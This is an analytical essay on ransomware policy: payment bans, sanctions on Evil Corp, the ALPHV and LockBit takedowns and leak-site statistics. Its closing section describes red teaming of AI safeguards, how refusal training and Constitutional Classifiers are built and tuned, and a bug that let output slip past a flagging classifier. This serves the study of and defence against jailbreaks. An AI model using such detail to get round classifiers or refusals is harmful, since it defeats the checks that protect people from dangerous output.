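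Public counts this small would hide even a strong effect. If a state normally has two known attacks a year, it should expect six in three years. A ban that halved the risk would cut the expected number to three, but even without a ban there would be three or fewer about 15% of the time, assuming that attacks are independent and the underlying risk is constant. With ten attacks a year, as in the state's fuller records, the three-year count would fall by half or more by chance less than 1% of the time.

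Florida's figures don't show whether its payment ban worked, either. Cyber Florida, a state-funded cybersecurity center, found 30 publicly reported incidents in the state from 2020 to 2024, compared with 18 from 2016 to 2019. The count includes hospitals and businesses, and the later period starts two and a half years before the ban.

A better test would compare how attacks changed over the same months for victims covered by a ban and victims not covered. North Carolina's ban applies to schools, while Florida's applies to cities but not schools. If bans deter attackers, attacks on schools should have fallen in North Carolina relative to Florida after the bans began, and neighboring states could serve as a further check. Researchers would need monthly counts that include unpublicized attacks. They would also need a record of who paid, because payment rates were falling elsewhere without a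 ban. Both states require public bodies to report attacks, and Florida asks for the date of the last backup and details of the ransom demand, according to the law firm Hunton. But North Carolina law protects these reports from public disclosure, according to the UNC School of Government, so outsiders can't run the test.

### Britain's plan and its unpublished list

On December 3, 2026 the British government announced a wider ban. It would cover the public sector, including schools, councils and hospitals, and operators of critical national infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), calls the ban the first of its kind, but only its breadth is new, since North Carolina had banned payments by public bodies five years earlier. The ban still needs legislation, which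 the government intends to include in its National Security Bill.

The British ban would close the two largest gaps in North Carolina's law, because it would also apply to extortion over stolen data alone and organizations that broke it could face fines. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes both details to the BBC.

The government has weakened its plans for victims outside the ban. It had proposed that they tell officials before paying a ransom, so that officials could block payments that would breach sanctions, but the December announcement did not mention this. Medium and large organizations would instead have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). They would disclose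 payments only after making them. The reports could still provide the evidence that the American states lack, especially if mandatory reporting began some months before the ban and gave researchers a baseline.

The government says it will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them, but for security reasons it won't publish a definitive list. That concern is reasonable, because a list could help a hostile state choose targets. But attackers can't avoid the companies covered by the ban if they don't know which ones they are. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who could not tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond.

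How much this matters depends on how many companies the ban covers. Suppose it covers 30 of 100 similar companies, a quarter of companies pay when they are free to, and covered companies never pay. If the list is public, attackers can skip those 30. If it is secret, they can't tell which companies are covered, and they can expect 17 or 18 of the 100 to pay instead of 25. Secrecy therefore spreads a weaker deterrent across all 100 companies, including the 70 that may still pay. A drop of this size might change little, since Clop kept launching new campaigns after its payment rate had fallen much further.

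Secrecy matters less for public bodies, which attackers can usually recognize. StateScoop reports that Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, doubted that foreign criminals always could, because they may not realize that some public bodies call themselves corporations. One compromise would be to publish precise criteria for coverage, such as a company's sector and size, without naming anyone. Attackers could then work out most of the list, which would help deterrence and weaken the security case for keeping the names secret.

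### Whether victims obey

None of the ten North Carolina victims paid, which is the best evidence that public bodies comply with bans. That evidence is weaker than it looks because few of them might have paid even without the ban, in which case it prevented few payments. Data from Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst at Recorded Future, which owns The Record, showed that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay.

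Payment bans are harder to uphold in an emergency. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consulting firm in North Carolina, predicted that officials would quickly break the law if an attack left a local 911 center unable to answer calls. A Pennsylvania bill addressed such cases by allowing payments when the governor declared a disaster. That exception would prevent some terrible outcomes, but attackers would also learn from it which services to hit, and how badly, to get paid.

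Violations of a payment ban can also be hard to detect. Liska described a school that pays through an incident response firm and records the ransom as part of a monthly fee. The attackers would have the transaction record and the chat, so they could then demand more money to keep the illegal payment secret, a new kind of extortion created by the ban. Heavier penalties would discourage such payments, but they would also make the blackmail more effective against anyone who had paid.

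### Whether attackers choose

Critics most often object that attackers don't choose their victims carefully enough for a ban to matter. John Stark, a cybersecurity consultant who teaches law at Duke University, said that attackers may not know individual states' laws, and that many send malicious links to everyone they can. Zorz reports that participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defense think tank, had the same doubt about a British ban. They added that British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world's total, so a British ban would barely reduce the criminals' income.

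The objection is strong against the claim that a ban prevents break-ins, but weaker against the claim that it prevents extortion. Attackers usually decide whom to extort only once they have access, and the brokers who assess a victim's wealth before selling that access could also check whether the victim is allowed to pay. Callow, himself a critic of the bans, gave some evidence that attackers respond to who pays. He thought that two payments of about half a million dollars each, by the Florida cities of Riviera Beach and Lake City in June 2019, had led attackers to see the public sector as lucrative. If attackers can learn that from payments, they should eventually learn the opposite from consistent refusals. But attackers who are already inside a network have less work left to do, so *p* has to fall further before they give up on the victim.

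Callow also argued that groups have an interest in attacking states with bans, because if they stopped, other states would copy the ban. But affiliates act largely for themselves. An affiliate who attacks a county that can't pay bears the whole burden, while all ransomware criminals share the benefit. Large groups might think strategically in this way, but most affiliates have little reason to work unpaid. Liska worried instead that attackers would act out of spite, and admitted he was surprised that North Carolina had not suffered more attacks.

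If attackers do choose their targets, a local ban may only divert them to victims it doesn't cover. According to Route Fifty's *NC prohibits agencies from paying ransoms* (2022), legislators in North Carolina and Pennsylvania suggested that attackers would look for victims in other states, and a sponsor of the North Carolina bill said it was meant to "take a target off of North Carolina's back." That would help North Carolina, but the country as a whole would gain only if the new victims were harder to attack or less willing to pay. Within a state, the likeliest new targets are organizations that the ban leaves out, such as private companies or Florida's schools. A national ban on all victims would remove these alternatives, but it would do much more harm to victims that can't recover on their own.

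This is the main reason many experts who dislike ransom payments still oppose a ban. The Ransomware Task Force, an American group with White House backing, agreed in 2021 that payments should be discouraged but could not agree on whether to ban them. It later warned that a US ban would at that time worsen the harm to victims and the economy, because most organizations were unprepared and some small businesses would not survive a long shutdown. IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* describes the group's milestones to reach before a possible ban. Supporters of a ban reply that it also gives organizations a reason to prepare. Main argued that settling whether to pay in advance lets North Carolina's response team concentrate on recovery.

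Both sides could be right if the ban came with money for recovery. North Carolina's ban included none, although the state stood to receive about $26.4 million in federal cybersecurity funds over four years. Britain is offering £90 million, but the money is earmarked for small and medium-sized businesses, while the ban applies mainly to hospitals, councils, schools and infrastructure operators.

### Sanctions, a ban on paying particular criminals

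The United States has for years also banned payments based on who receives the money. On December 5, 2019, the Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group that had used malware called Dridex to steal more than $100 million through hundreds of banks, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware*. The sanctions made it illegal for American victims to pay the group. Prosecutors charged two members the same day, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to the leader's capture or conviction.

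OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, describes the consequences for victims in its *Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2020). It can impose civil penalties on a company that paid a sanctioned group, even if the company did not know, and had no reason to know, that the group was sanctioned. Insurers, banks and response firms that help with the payment run the same risk. Victims may apply for a license to pay, but OFAC's default is to refuse.

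When a ban covers only certain victims, as with the secret British list, attackers have to work out who may pay. Sanctions instead require victims to work out who is attacking them. A sanctioned group has a strong reason to hide its identity, as Evil Corp repeatedly did.

| Date | What happened | Months after the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | US sanctions; the group is using ransomware called BitPaymer | 0 |
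| May 2020 | It replaces BitPaymer with WastedLocker | 5 |
| October 2020 | OFAC publishes its advisory, after which WastedLocker attacks stop | 10 |
| December 2020 to about March 2021 | It uses Hades, Phoenix Locker and PayloadBIN | 12 to 15 |
| By June 2022 | Mandiant finds the group using LockBit's software | At most 30 |

The dates for the group's own software come from Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, and the rest of the sequence comes from OFAC and from *To HADES and Back* (2022), an investigation of the group by the security company Mandiant. The first interval is an imperfect measure of how fast the group reacted, because it may have needed new software even without sanctions. According to the National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024), the group had begun to split in mid-2019, and the members who stayed then started work on the program that became WastedLocker. The change after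 the advisory is easier to connect to the law, because the group dropped a program that researchers had publicly linked to it and had others in use about two months later.

New names hid Evil Corp's involvement for a while at best. The security company NCC Group attributed WastedLocker to Evil Corp in June 2020, about a month after it appeared. The Hades name worked for longer. In June 2021, some three months after Evil Corp had apparently stopped using Hades, another security company, Secureworks, still attributed it to a separate group. A victim with a few days to decide whether to pay could hardly be expected to identify the attacker more accurately than a security company.

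LockBit hid Evil Corp better because many unrelated affiliates used the same software. To recognize the group, investigators now had to study how the intruders had got in before any ransomware ran. Mandiant thought the switch might also have saved money, since frequent rewriting and renaming had taken developers' time. But the group now had to share its ransoms with LockBit. LockBit's administrator evidently saw a danger in the association too. After Mandiant's report, he listed Mandiant on LockBit's leak site as if it were a victim, but the supposed leak was a denial that LockBit worked with Evil Corp.

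The sanctions did not stop Evil Corp from collecting ransoms, but they may have made it harder. One Phoenix Locker attack brought in $40 million, then the largest ransom payment on record, more than a year after the sanctions if the dates in the table are right. Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, the group's second-in-command, later made more than 60 versions of LockBit's ransomware and tried to extort at least $100 million. Yet in *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), the National Crime Agency said that the harm attributed to the group had fallen significantly since 2019, that ransoms had become harder to collect, and that the group had turned from mass attacks to fewer, richer victims. The agency is not neutral, because it supported the American action, and the charges and the split within the group may explain part of the decline. Mandiant's findings support the agency on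 one point, that some negotiators refused to arrange payments to sanctioned groups.

Sanctions also offer a rough test of whether attackers avoid victims who are legally barred from paying. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned LockBit's administrator, which in effect made it illegal for American and British organizations to pay any LockBit affiliate. If affiliates avoided such victims, the American and British share of LockBit's victims should have dropped, but Sophos found that it stayed fairly constant through September. The National Crime Agency believed that many of LockBit's listings from this period were false, so the result is only modest evidence against the deterrence argument. Affiliates may also have expected victims to pay illegally. They had some reason to, since British authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026.

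Enforcement is difficult partly because even investigators may not know who received a payment. In 2022, Mandiant had strong technical evidence that Evil Corp was using LockBit, but the authorities could identify Ryzhenkov as a LockBit affiliate only from data on LockBit's systems, which police seized in February 2024.

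## Takedowns, arrests and the return of ransomware groups

Police could identify Ryzhenkov from the LockBit data because a ransomware group keeps records much as a software company does. Its servers hold accounts for its affiliates, logs of their chats with victims and a panel for managing attacks. Police who seize the servers can cut off every affiliate at once and learn who many of them are. But police can rarely arrest the group's leaders, who often live in countries that are unlikely to prosecute them, so the leaders can rebuild the group or rename it, and the affiliates can join another.

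### What groups did after 29 interventions

To find out how often groups come back, Meurs and colleagues used data from the groups' own leak sites, covering 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups up to March 4, 2024. They searched for official action against each group and found 29 interventions of five kinds: arrests, sanctions, freezes of cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and takedowns of leak sites. They included one takedown by Ukrainian activists. They counted a group as continuing if it listed new victims after an intervention, and as stopped if it listed none, unless they found that it had rebranded.

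In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already stopped or rebranded before the intervention. In the other 17 cases, the group continued in eight, stopped in seven and rebranded in two.

| Intervention | Group already gone | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
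| Takedown alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrests, a decryption tool or both | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Takedowns have the best record. The group stopped after five of the eight takedowns that hit an active group, compared with two of the nine other interventions. With so few cases, though, a gap at least this large in favor of takedowns would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if takedowns worked no better than the other interventions.

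Takedowns without other measures also came soonest, an average of 197 days after a group's first listed victim, compared with 399 days for arrests and 727 for sanctions. By the time governments imposed sanctions, the average group's leak site had been inactive for more than seven months. Authorities need to know a person's name to arrest or sanction them, but they can seize a server without knowing who runs it.

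The timing of some groups' last listed victims suggests that the interventions made those groups stop. NetWalker and Hive listed their last victims on the day of their takedowns, and Ragnar Locker listed its last victim five days before its takedown. Groups that faced an intervention had typically run their leak sites for about a year or longer, so three such coincidences are unlikely. This timing is better evidence than the researchers' test of whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero. That test is too easy to pass because groups also close for other reasons, such as internal quarrels.

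### The claim of little displacement

Meurs and colleagues conclude that the interventions displaced little crime. They give two reasons, neither of them strong: only two groups rebranded afterwards, and the groups that continued usually had fewer victims than before.

The count of rebrandings depends on some generous decisions about which groups stopped and which continued under another name. The study counts DarkSide as having stopped after a takedown in May 2021, but its own list of rebrandings shows DarkSide becoming BlackMatter and then ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. It is also unclear whether the authorities took down DarkSide's site, since the group may have done so itself to prepare for the new name. Nine months after Hive's takedown, its software reappeared, used by a group called Hunters International. Hive's operators said they had sold the software, and the researchers accepted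 that the two groups were separate.

The study also counts Egregor twice among the seven stops, once for arrests and once for a takedown six days later. It credits one stop to sanctions, but its list of dates shows that in all five sanctions cases the group had already listed its last victim before the sanctions. Egregor and Ragnar Locker are the clearest examples of groups that stopped for good.

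Counting only what happens after an intervention also leaves out groups that react before it. In eight of the 12 cases where the group was already gone, it had rebranded. Some of those groups may have changed their names because they expected police to intervene, in which case the threat of intervention displaced them.

The fall in victims among continuing groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143), and some groups grew.

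| Group and intervention | Victims listed before | Victims listed after |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHV, takedown and decryption tool | 687 | 64 |
| Avaddon, decryption tool | 23 | 173 |
| Black Basta, decryption tool | 382 | 42 |
| Clop, arrests | 66 | 464 |
| Clop, cryptocurrency freeze | 131 | 399 |
| LockBit, arrest of an affiliate | 902 | 691 |
| LockBit, takedown, arrests and decryption tool | 1,574 | 19 |
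| REvil, decryption tool | 312 | 5 |
| Trigona, takedown | 35 | 13 |

These are raw totals over periods of very different lengths. ALPHV listed 687 victims in about two years before its takedown, or roughly 28 a month, and 64 in the eleven weeks after it, or roughly 26 a month. The fall in its total therefore mostly reflects the shorter period. For LockBit, the data end only two weeks after the takedown. Clop's growth is also hard to interpret, because the period after the arrests runs for almost three years and includes the huge MOVEit campaign.

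Among continuing groups, the study found a significant change only in the share of victims from technology-intensive sectors. The text describes this as a decrease, but the study's figures show that the share rose in seven of the nine comparisons.

The study's largest gap is affiliates, because a leak site shows whose software an attacker used but not who carried out the attack. If a takedown drives 20 affiliates from one group to another, the first group's victims fall, the second group's rise, and the study counts the takedown as a success with no displacement. Offenders can still lose something by moving. Meurs and colleagues cite research on 220 drug sellers who changed markets after police closed the one they had used. Most of them started again under new identities, giving up the reputations that had brought them customers.

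The researchers recommend that police carry out frequent small interventions instead of waiting for one large operation, and that they vary the type unpredictably. Many of the 13 experts they interviewed were skeptical of small actions. Nine thought that taking down a leak site was mainly symbolic, and one analyst expected groups to return within a few months. The study can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't compare a series of small interventions with a single large one. But there is a good argument for variety, because a group that expects only server seizures can prepare by keeping spare copies of its servers, and those copies won't help if police freeze its money or arrest a partner.

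### ALPHV, from takedown to exit in ten weeks

The study's data end just as the effects of two major takedowns were becoming visible. ALPHV appeared in December 2021 and grew into the world's second most prolific ransomware service. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Takes Down BlackCat Ransomware, Releases Free Decryption Tool*, the FBI infiltrated the group through an informant who became an affiliate, which gave investigators access to the panel the group used to manage its victims.

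The U.S. Department of Justice announced the operation on December 19, 2023. *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant* reports that the group had more than 1,000 victims and that the authorities offered a decryption tool to over 500 of them. Those victims no longer needed to buy a key, whatever the group did next.

The group responded within hours. A spokesperson said the group had "unseized" its websites, and it moved to new ones. It also lifted its limits on which targets affiliates could attack. "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere," the spokesperson wrote, in a message quoted by the HIPAA Journal. The only remaining rule was a ban on attacks in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries.

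Affiliates appear to have taken up the invitation. In an advisory reported by CPO Magazine, the FBI and two other US agencies counted nearly 70 victims on the leak site since mid-December, with healthcare the most common sector. The agencies thought this was probably a response to the administrator's message. ALPHV claimed Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States, as one of its victims.

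The takedown therefore seems to have left ALPHV's rate of attack almost unchanged for ten weeks while making its choice of victims worse. ALPHV's operators openly retaliated, which suggests that the advice in situational crime prevention to avoid provoking offenders can apply even to professional extortionists. It is harder to say how many hospitals would have escaped attack if the police had done nothing, because ransomware groups often enforce their rules on targets poorly and the advisory counted only victims that the group chose to list.

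ALPHV listed its last victim in the study's data on March 1, 2024. It closed after the attack on Change Healthcare, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* calls the closure an apparent exit scam. In an exit scam, the operators of a criminal service shut it down and keep the money they owe their partners, sometimes claiming that the police closed it.

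The takedown may have made it more attractive for the operators to cheat their affiliates. A group's operators normally have a strong reason to pay affiliates, because affiliates who trust them bring in more ransoms. If affiliates are already leaving, the operators have less future income to lose and may do better by taking one large sum and disappearing.

LockBit's registrations suggest that affiliates were leaving ALPHV. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* (2024) examined the list of affiliates that police found on LockBit's servers. Twenty had registered in December 2023, about twice the monthly average for the previous 18 months, when 173 registered in total. LockBit's administrator had publicly invited ALPHV's affiliates to join. Trend Micro could not prove that the newcomers came from ALPHV, but the timing fits, and a count of rebrandings would miss this kind of displacement. Any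 who did come from ALPHV had joined a group whose systems the police would seize two months later.

### LockBit and the attack on its reputation

LockBit was an even larger target. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* attributes a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in the year before the takedown to the group. On February 19, 2024, LockBit's websites stopped responding. An hour later they came back with a notice that the agency now controlled them.

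The police had also obtained the software's source code, about 1,000 decryption keys and the panel that affiliates used to build attacks. They kept the leak site online in its original design for a week before closing it. They used its countdown timers, with which LockBit had threatened to publish victims' data, to release indictments, news of arrests and descriptions of the group's operations. Affiliates who logged in found a personal message telling them that the police knew about them and might be in touch.

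The operation was meant to shut down LockBit's servers and to make the group look like a bad business partner. The seized records helped with the second aim. According to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, which the National Crime Agency published on May 7, 2024, 75 of the 194 affiliates the agency identified had never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. As many as 114 people had therefore paid thousands to join the program and earned nothing from it.

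Victims learned that LockBit could not be trusted either. It had kept data that victims had paid to have deleted, and some of the decryption tools it supplied did not work. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit had apologized, provided a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The records showed that the affiliate had stayed, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms. The May announcement also named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity.

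By February 24, five days after the takedown, LockBit had a new leak site, and it soon listed new names. Most of this apparent recovery was fake. Trend Micro checked the first 95 victims on the site and found that LockBit had attacked more than two thirds of them before the takedown. It had copied others from rival groups, mostly ALPHV. In the three weeks after the takedown, Trend Micro saw signs of only one small campaign, aimed at South Korea, in which the attackers asked one victim for $2,800. Meurs and colleagues had counted LockBit as continuing because of 19 listings in this period, many of which may have been old attacks.

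The National Crime Agency reported in May that, after the takedown, average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and the group was down to 69 active affiliates. The agency was assessing its own operation, and the second figure is hard to compare with the original 194, which counted every registered affiliate, including 46 who had never built an attack. Payments are a better measure of harm because a group can't inflate them by reposting old victims. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit were about 79% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first.

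The police operation probably didn't cause all of this decline. Two leading criminal forums had banned LockBit's administrator before the takedown, so the group's reputation was already suffering and he had fewer places to reassure his partners. Afterwards, a broker offering access to networks specified that nobody from LockBit should apply, while another demanded money the group still owed. LockBit removed affiliates who had brought in no payments and started requiring a deposit from new ones. The deposit could keep informants out, but it also discouraged recruits when rival groups were easy to join.

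Lizzie Cookson of Coveware said in comments for a Chainalysis report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that other groups had quickly taken over the lost market share after earlier takedowns and closures, but not after LockBit and ALPHV fell. Instead, more criminals worked alone. This is some of the best evidence that the operations against the two groups did more than move the same attacks to other names.

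In the first quarter of 2026, two years after the takedown, LockBit was again one of the four leading groups, with a new version of its software, according to a summary of a Check Point report in daily.dev's *The State of Ransomware*. Only 21% of its victims were American. The summary puts the historical share at more than half, although Meurs and colleagues found a share of 36% for LockBit before the takedown. The share would be expected to fall if the sanctions on Khoroshev had finally pushed affiliates away from victims who can't legally pay. But the fall could also reflect which stolen access LockBit had, since that often affects the countries in which a group finds its victims.

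LockBit took five days to replace its website after the takedown and two years to regain a leading position, which it soon lost. It listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had left the top ten by the third, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. Researchers suggested that affiliates who had moved to other groups after the takedown had formed new partnerships and saw no reason to go back.

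### Shorter-lived ransomware

ALPHV and LockBit were unusual because each had lasted at least two years when police acted against them. Chainalysis found that the average ransomware strain (one distinct program) stayed active for 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022, according to The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by $300 million in 2022*.

Chainalysis attributed the short lifespans of ransomware strains to many attackers using several strains to hide their activity. Evil Corp, for example, changed its software rapidly after the American sanctions. On this view, a short-lived strain is often a sign that its users have successfully moved to another, and strain lifespans are a poor measure of how quickly the authorities were destroying ransomware. The attackers still had to write or buy new software and establish a new name, so pressure from police and sanctions could have raised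 their costs without stopping them.

The trend may also be partly an artifact of how lifespans were measured. CoinMarketCap's *Revenues from Ransomware Attacks Plunged 40% Last Year, Chainalysis Says* gives a corresponding figure of 3,907 days for 2012. That is nearly eleven years, so it most likely describes strains that first appeared around 2012 and were still active in 2022. If Chainalysis calculated the later figures the same way, a strain that first appeared in 2022 could have lasted at most a year by the time of the count, while one from 2020 could have lasted three. The average would then fall each year even if newer strains lasted just as long as older ones.

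### Less money, more victims and more groups

Ransomware groups' income is a more direct test of whether backups, refusals to pay, sanctions and takedowns are together making ransomware less lucrative. Chainalysis publishes an estimate of this income each year.

| Year | Estimated ransom payments worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | About $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
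| 2025 | $820 million so far |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis first estimated 2023 payments at $1.1 billion. The table's higher figure for that year is based on the decrease reported in TechTarget's *Chainalysis records 35% decrease in ransom payments in 2024*. The first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so a 35% decrease implies that the 2023 total was about $1.25 billion.

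US government records also show a peak in 2023. Using reports filed by banks and other financial companies, FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime office, counted 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments that year, both record highs. Incidents fell slightly to 1,476 in 2024.

Payments in 2025 were about a third below the 2023 peak, but the decline from 2024 to 2025 may disappear. Chainalysis expects later discoveries to bring its 2025 total close to $900 million or above it, which would be about level with 2024. Even a large drop may not mean that defenses are winning, since the table shows that payments fell by 42% in 2022 and then more than doubled in 2023.

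It is also unclear which defense slowed the growth in attacks in 2024. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) attributed the slowdown to international police operations, but noted that attacks picked up again late in the year as new and rebranded variants appeared. The LockBit takedown came at the right time to explain part of the slowdown. However, growth as fast as 2023's, after a weak 2022, would probably have slowed anyway, and better backups and firmer refusals to pay were reducing attackers' income over the same period.

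Meanwhile, groups claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and Pogorelec reports that Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter. A record 117 groups listed at least one victim, and 42 of them had never done so before. The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims, so smaller groups accounted for most victims for the first time.

The top ten ransomware groups' share of the market has fluctuated rather than fallen steadily. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* put it at 56%, after several large groups had vanished. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reported that it had recovered to 71% by the first quarter of 2026 and described a market consolidating around fewer groups. Two quarters later the share was at its lowest ever. These swings are too fast to attribute to any one takedown.

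Takedowns and exit scams probably encourage small groups, because affiliates learn from them that a famous name attracts the police and may not protect their money. Starting a group has also become easier. Spanish and German police dismantled a group called KillSec in 2026 and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ cited by Chainalysis.

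Each takedown now achieves less because there are 117 groups, and even the largest account for only a modest share of attacks. The authorities have adapted by targeting suppliers that many groups share. In May 2025, an international campaign called Operation Endgame seized servers and disrupted several of the malicious programs that criminals use to get ransomware onto a network. The United States also sanctioned companies that knowingly host criminals' servers. Chainalysis judged that these measures had raised attackers' costs but not drastically reduced the number of attacks.

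### Why leak sites can fill up when fewer victims pay

The number of listed victims can reach a record without a record number of attacks. Groups mostly list victims who have not paid, so a rise in listings could mean that fewer victims are paying and that attackers are carrying out their threats more often, as the SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out.

Suppose that groups extort *A* victims, that a share *p* pays promptly, and that the groups list everyone else. The number of listings is then

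*L = A*(1 − *p*).

If half of 1,000 victims pay, the 500 who don't appear on leak sites. If only a fifth pay, 800 appear, which is 60% more for the same number of attacks. This complicates any study that uses leak sites to judge a takedown. Victims who hear that a group has lost its servers or keeps data it promised to delete may refuse to pay, so the group's listings could rise while the takedown is hurting it.

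But this effect is too small to explain the recent records. Coveware's payment rate fell from 25% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2025. By the formula, that drop would raise listings by about 7%, but they rose 50% in 2025. Listings then rose by about a third between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though Coveware's payment rate increased slightly, which should have reduced listings.

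The rest must come from more attacks, attackers listing a larger share of their victims, or false and repeated claims. There is some evidence for more attacks. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site database eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were making fewer large intrusions and pursuing many small and medium-sized companies, which they assumed would pay faster. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) mentions AI tools that speed up attacks as another possible cause.

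False claims are also common. One response firm told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from rivals in 2025, as LockBit did after its takedown. In the third quarter of 2026, a group called DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch, apparently of older cases. Coker reports that Comparitech, which keeps its own count, found 2,627 claimed attacks that quarter and that victims had confirmed 247 of them. Many real victims never confirm an attack, so some of the other 2,380 claims are true, but nobody outside the groups knows how many.

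## Refusals and classifiers

Researchers who count ransomware attacks depend on what criminals and victims choose to reveal. AI safeguards are easier to measure, because developers can invite skilled people to attack refusals and classifiers and record how long they take to succeed. These tests are known as red teaming.

### What refusal training misses

No set of training examples covers every way of asking for something harmful, so a model trained to refuse must generalize to new requests, and it does so imperfectly. It may answer a harmful request that looks unlike the examples, especially since the same training also rewards it for following instructions. Rewarding refusals more heavily would make the model refuse some of these requests, but it would also refuse harmless requests more often.

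*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measured how little refusal training stops when attackers are skilled. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated thousands of jailbreak attempts seeking information about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by its refusal training, blocked 14% of them. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed on a model without refusal training, so the test was deliberately hard, and the result doesn't show how the model handles plainly worded requests.

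The team also tried a sample of prompts that human testers had written to get past classifiers. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these, and the ordinary model to about 14%. Even the rate without refusal training was low, probably because the testers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. In both tests, refusal training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would have worked without it. Adding a classifier that reads the question cut the rate in the second test to 2%, and another that reads the answer cut it to 0.5%.

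### Building a classifier

Developers can train a classifier for a single task. Anthropic's team starts with a list of plain-language rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes questions and answers in each category. Other programs translate, paraphrase and rewrite these in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize a subject however someone presents it. The team adds harmless questions from contractors and trains a language model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples.

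In the first version, one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. This works only if the surrounding software stops the answer when the classifier flags it. During one test, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the apparent success came from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

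OpenAI's recent arrangement is similar. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, two versions of GPT-5.6 have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology for a slower model, which checks whether the response breaks OpenAI's policy.

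### Choosing a threshold

What a threshold costs in wrongly blocked requests depends on how rare misuse is. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. For every harmful request it stops, the classifier wrongly blocks

*f*(1 − *h*) / (*rh*)

harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.05% of the others. It stops 95 dangerous requests, misses five and turns away about 5,000 harmless ones, or 53 for each dangerous request it stops. If a lower threshold caught three more dangerous requests but doubled the error rate, the price would be another 5,000 wrongly blocked requests. It also follows that a single flag is weak evidence against the user who set it off.

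Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by first setting limits on acceptable errors. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the system to wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of longer conversations in a public collection of chats.

The resulting system, which covered only chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers extended the method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Wider coverage leads to more wrong refusals, mostly of people who work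 on subjects close to the forbidden ones.

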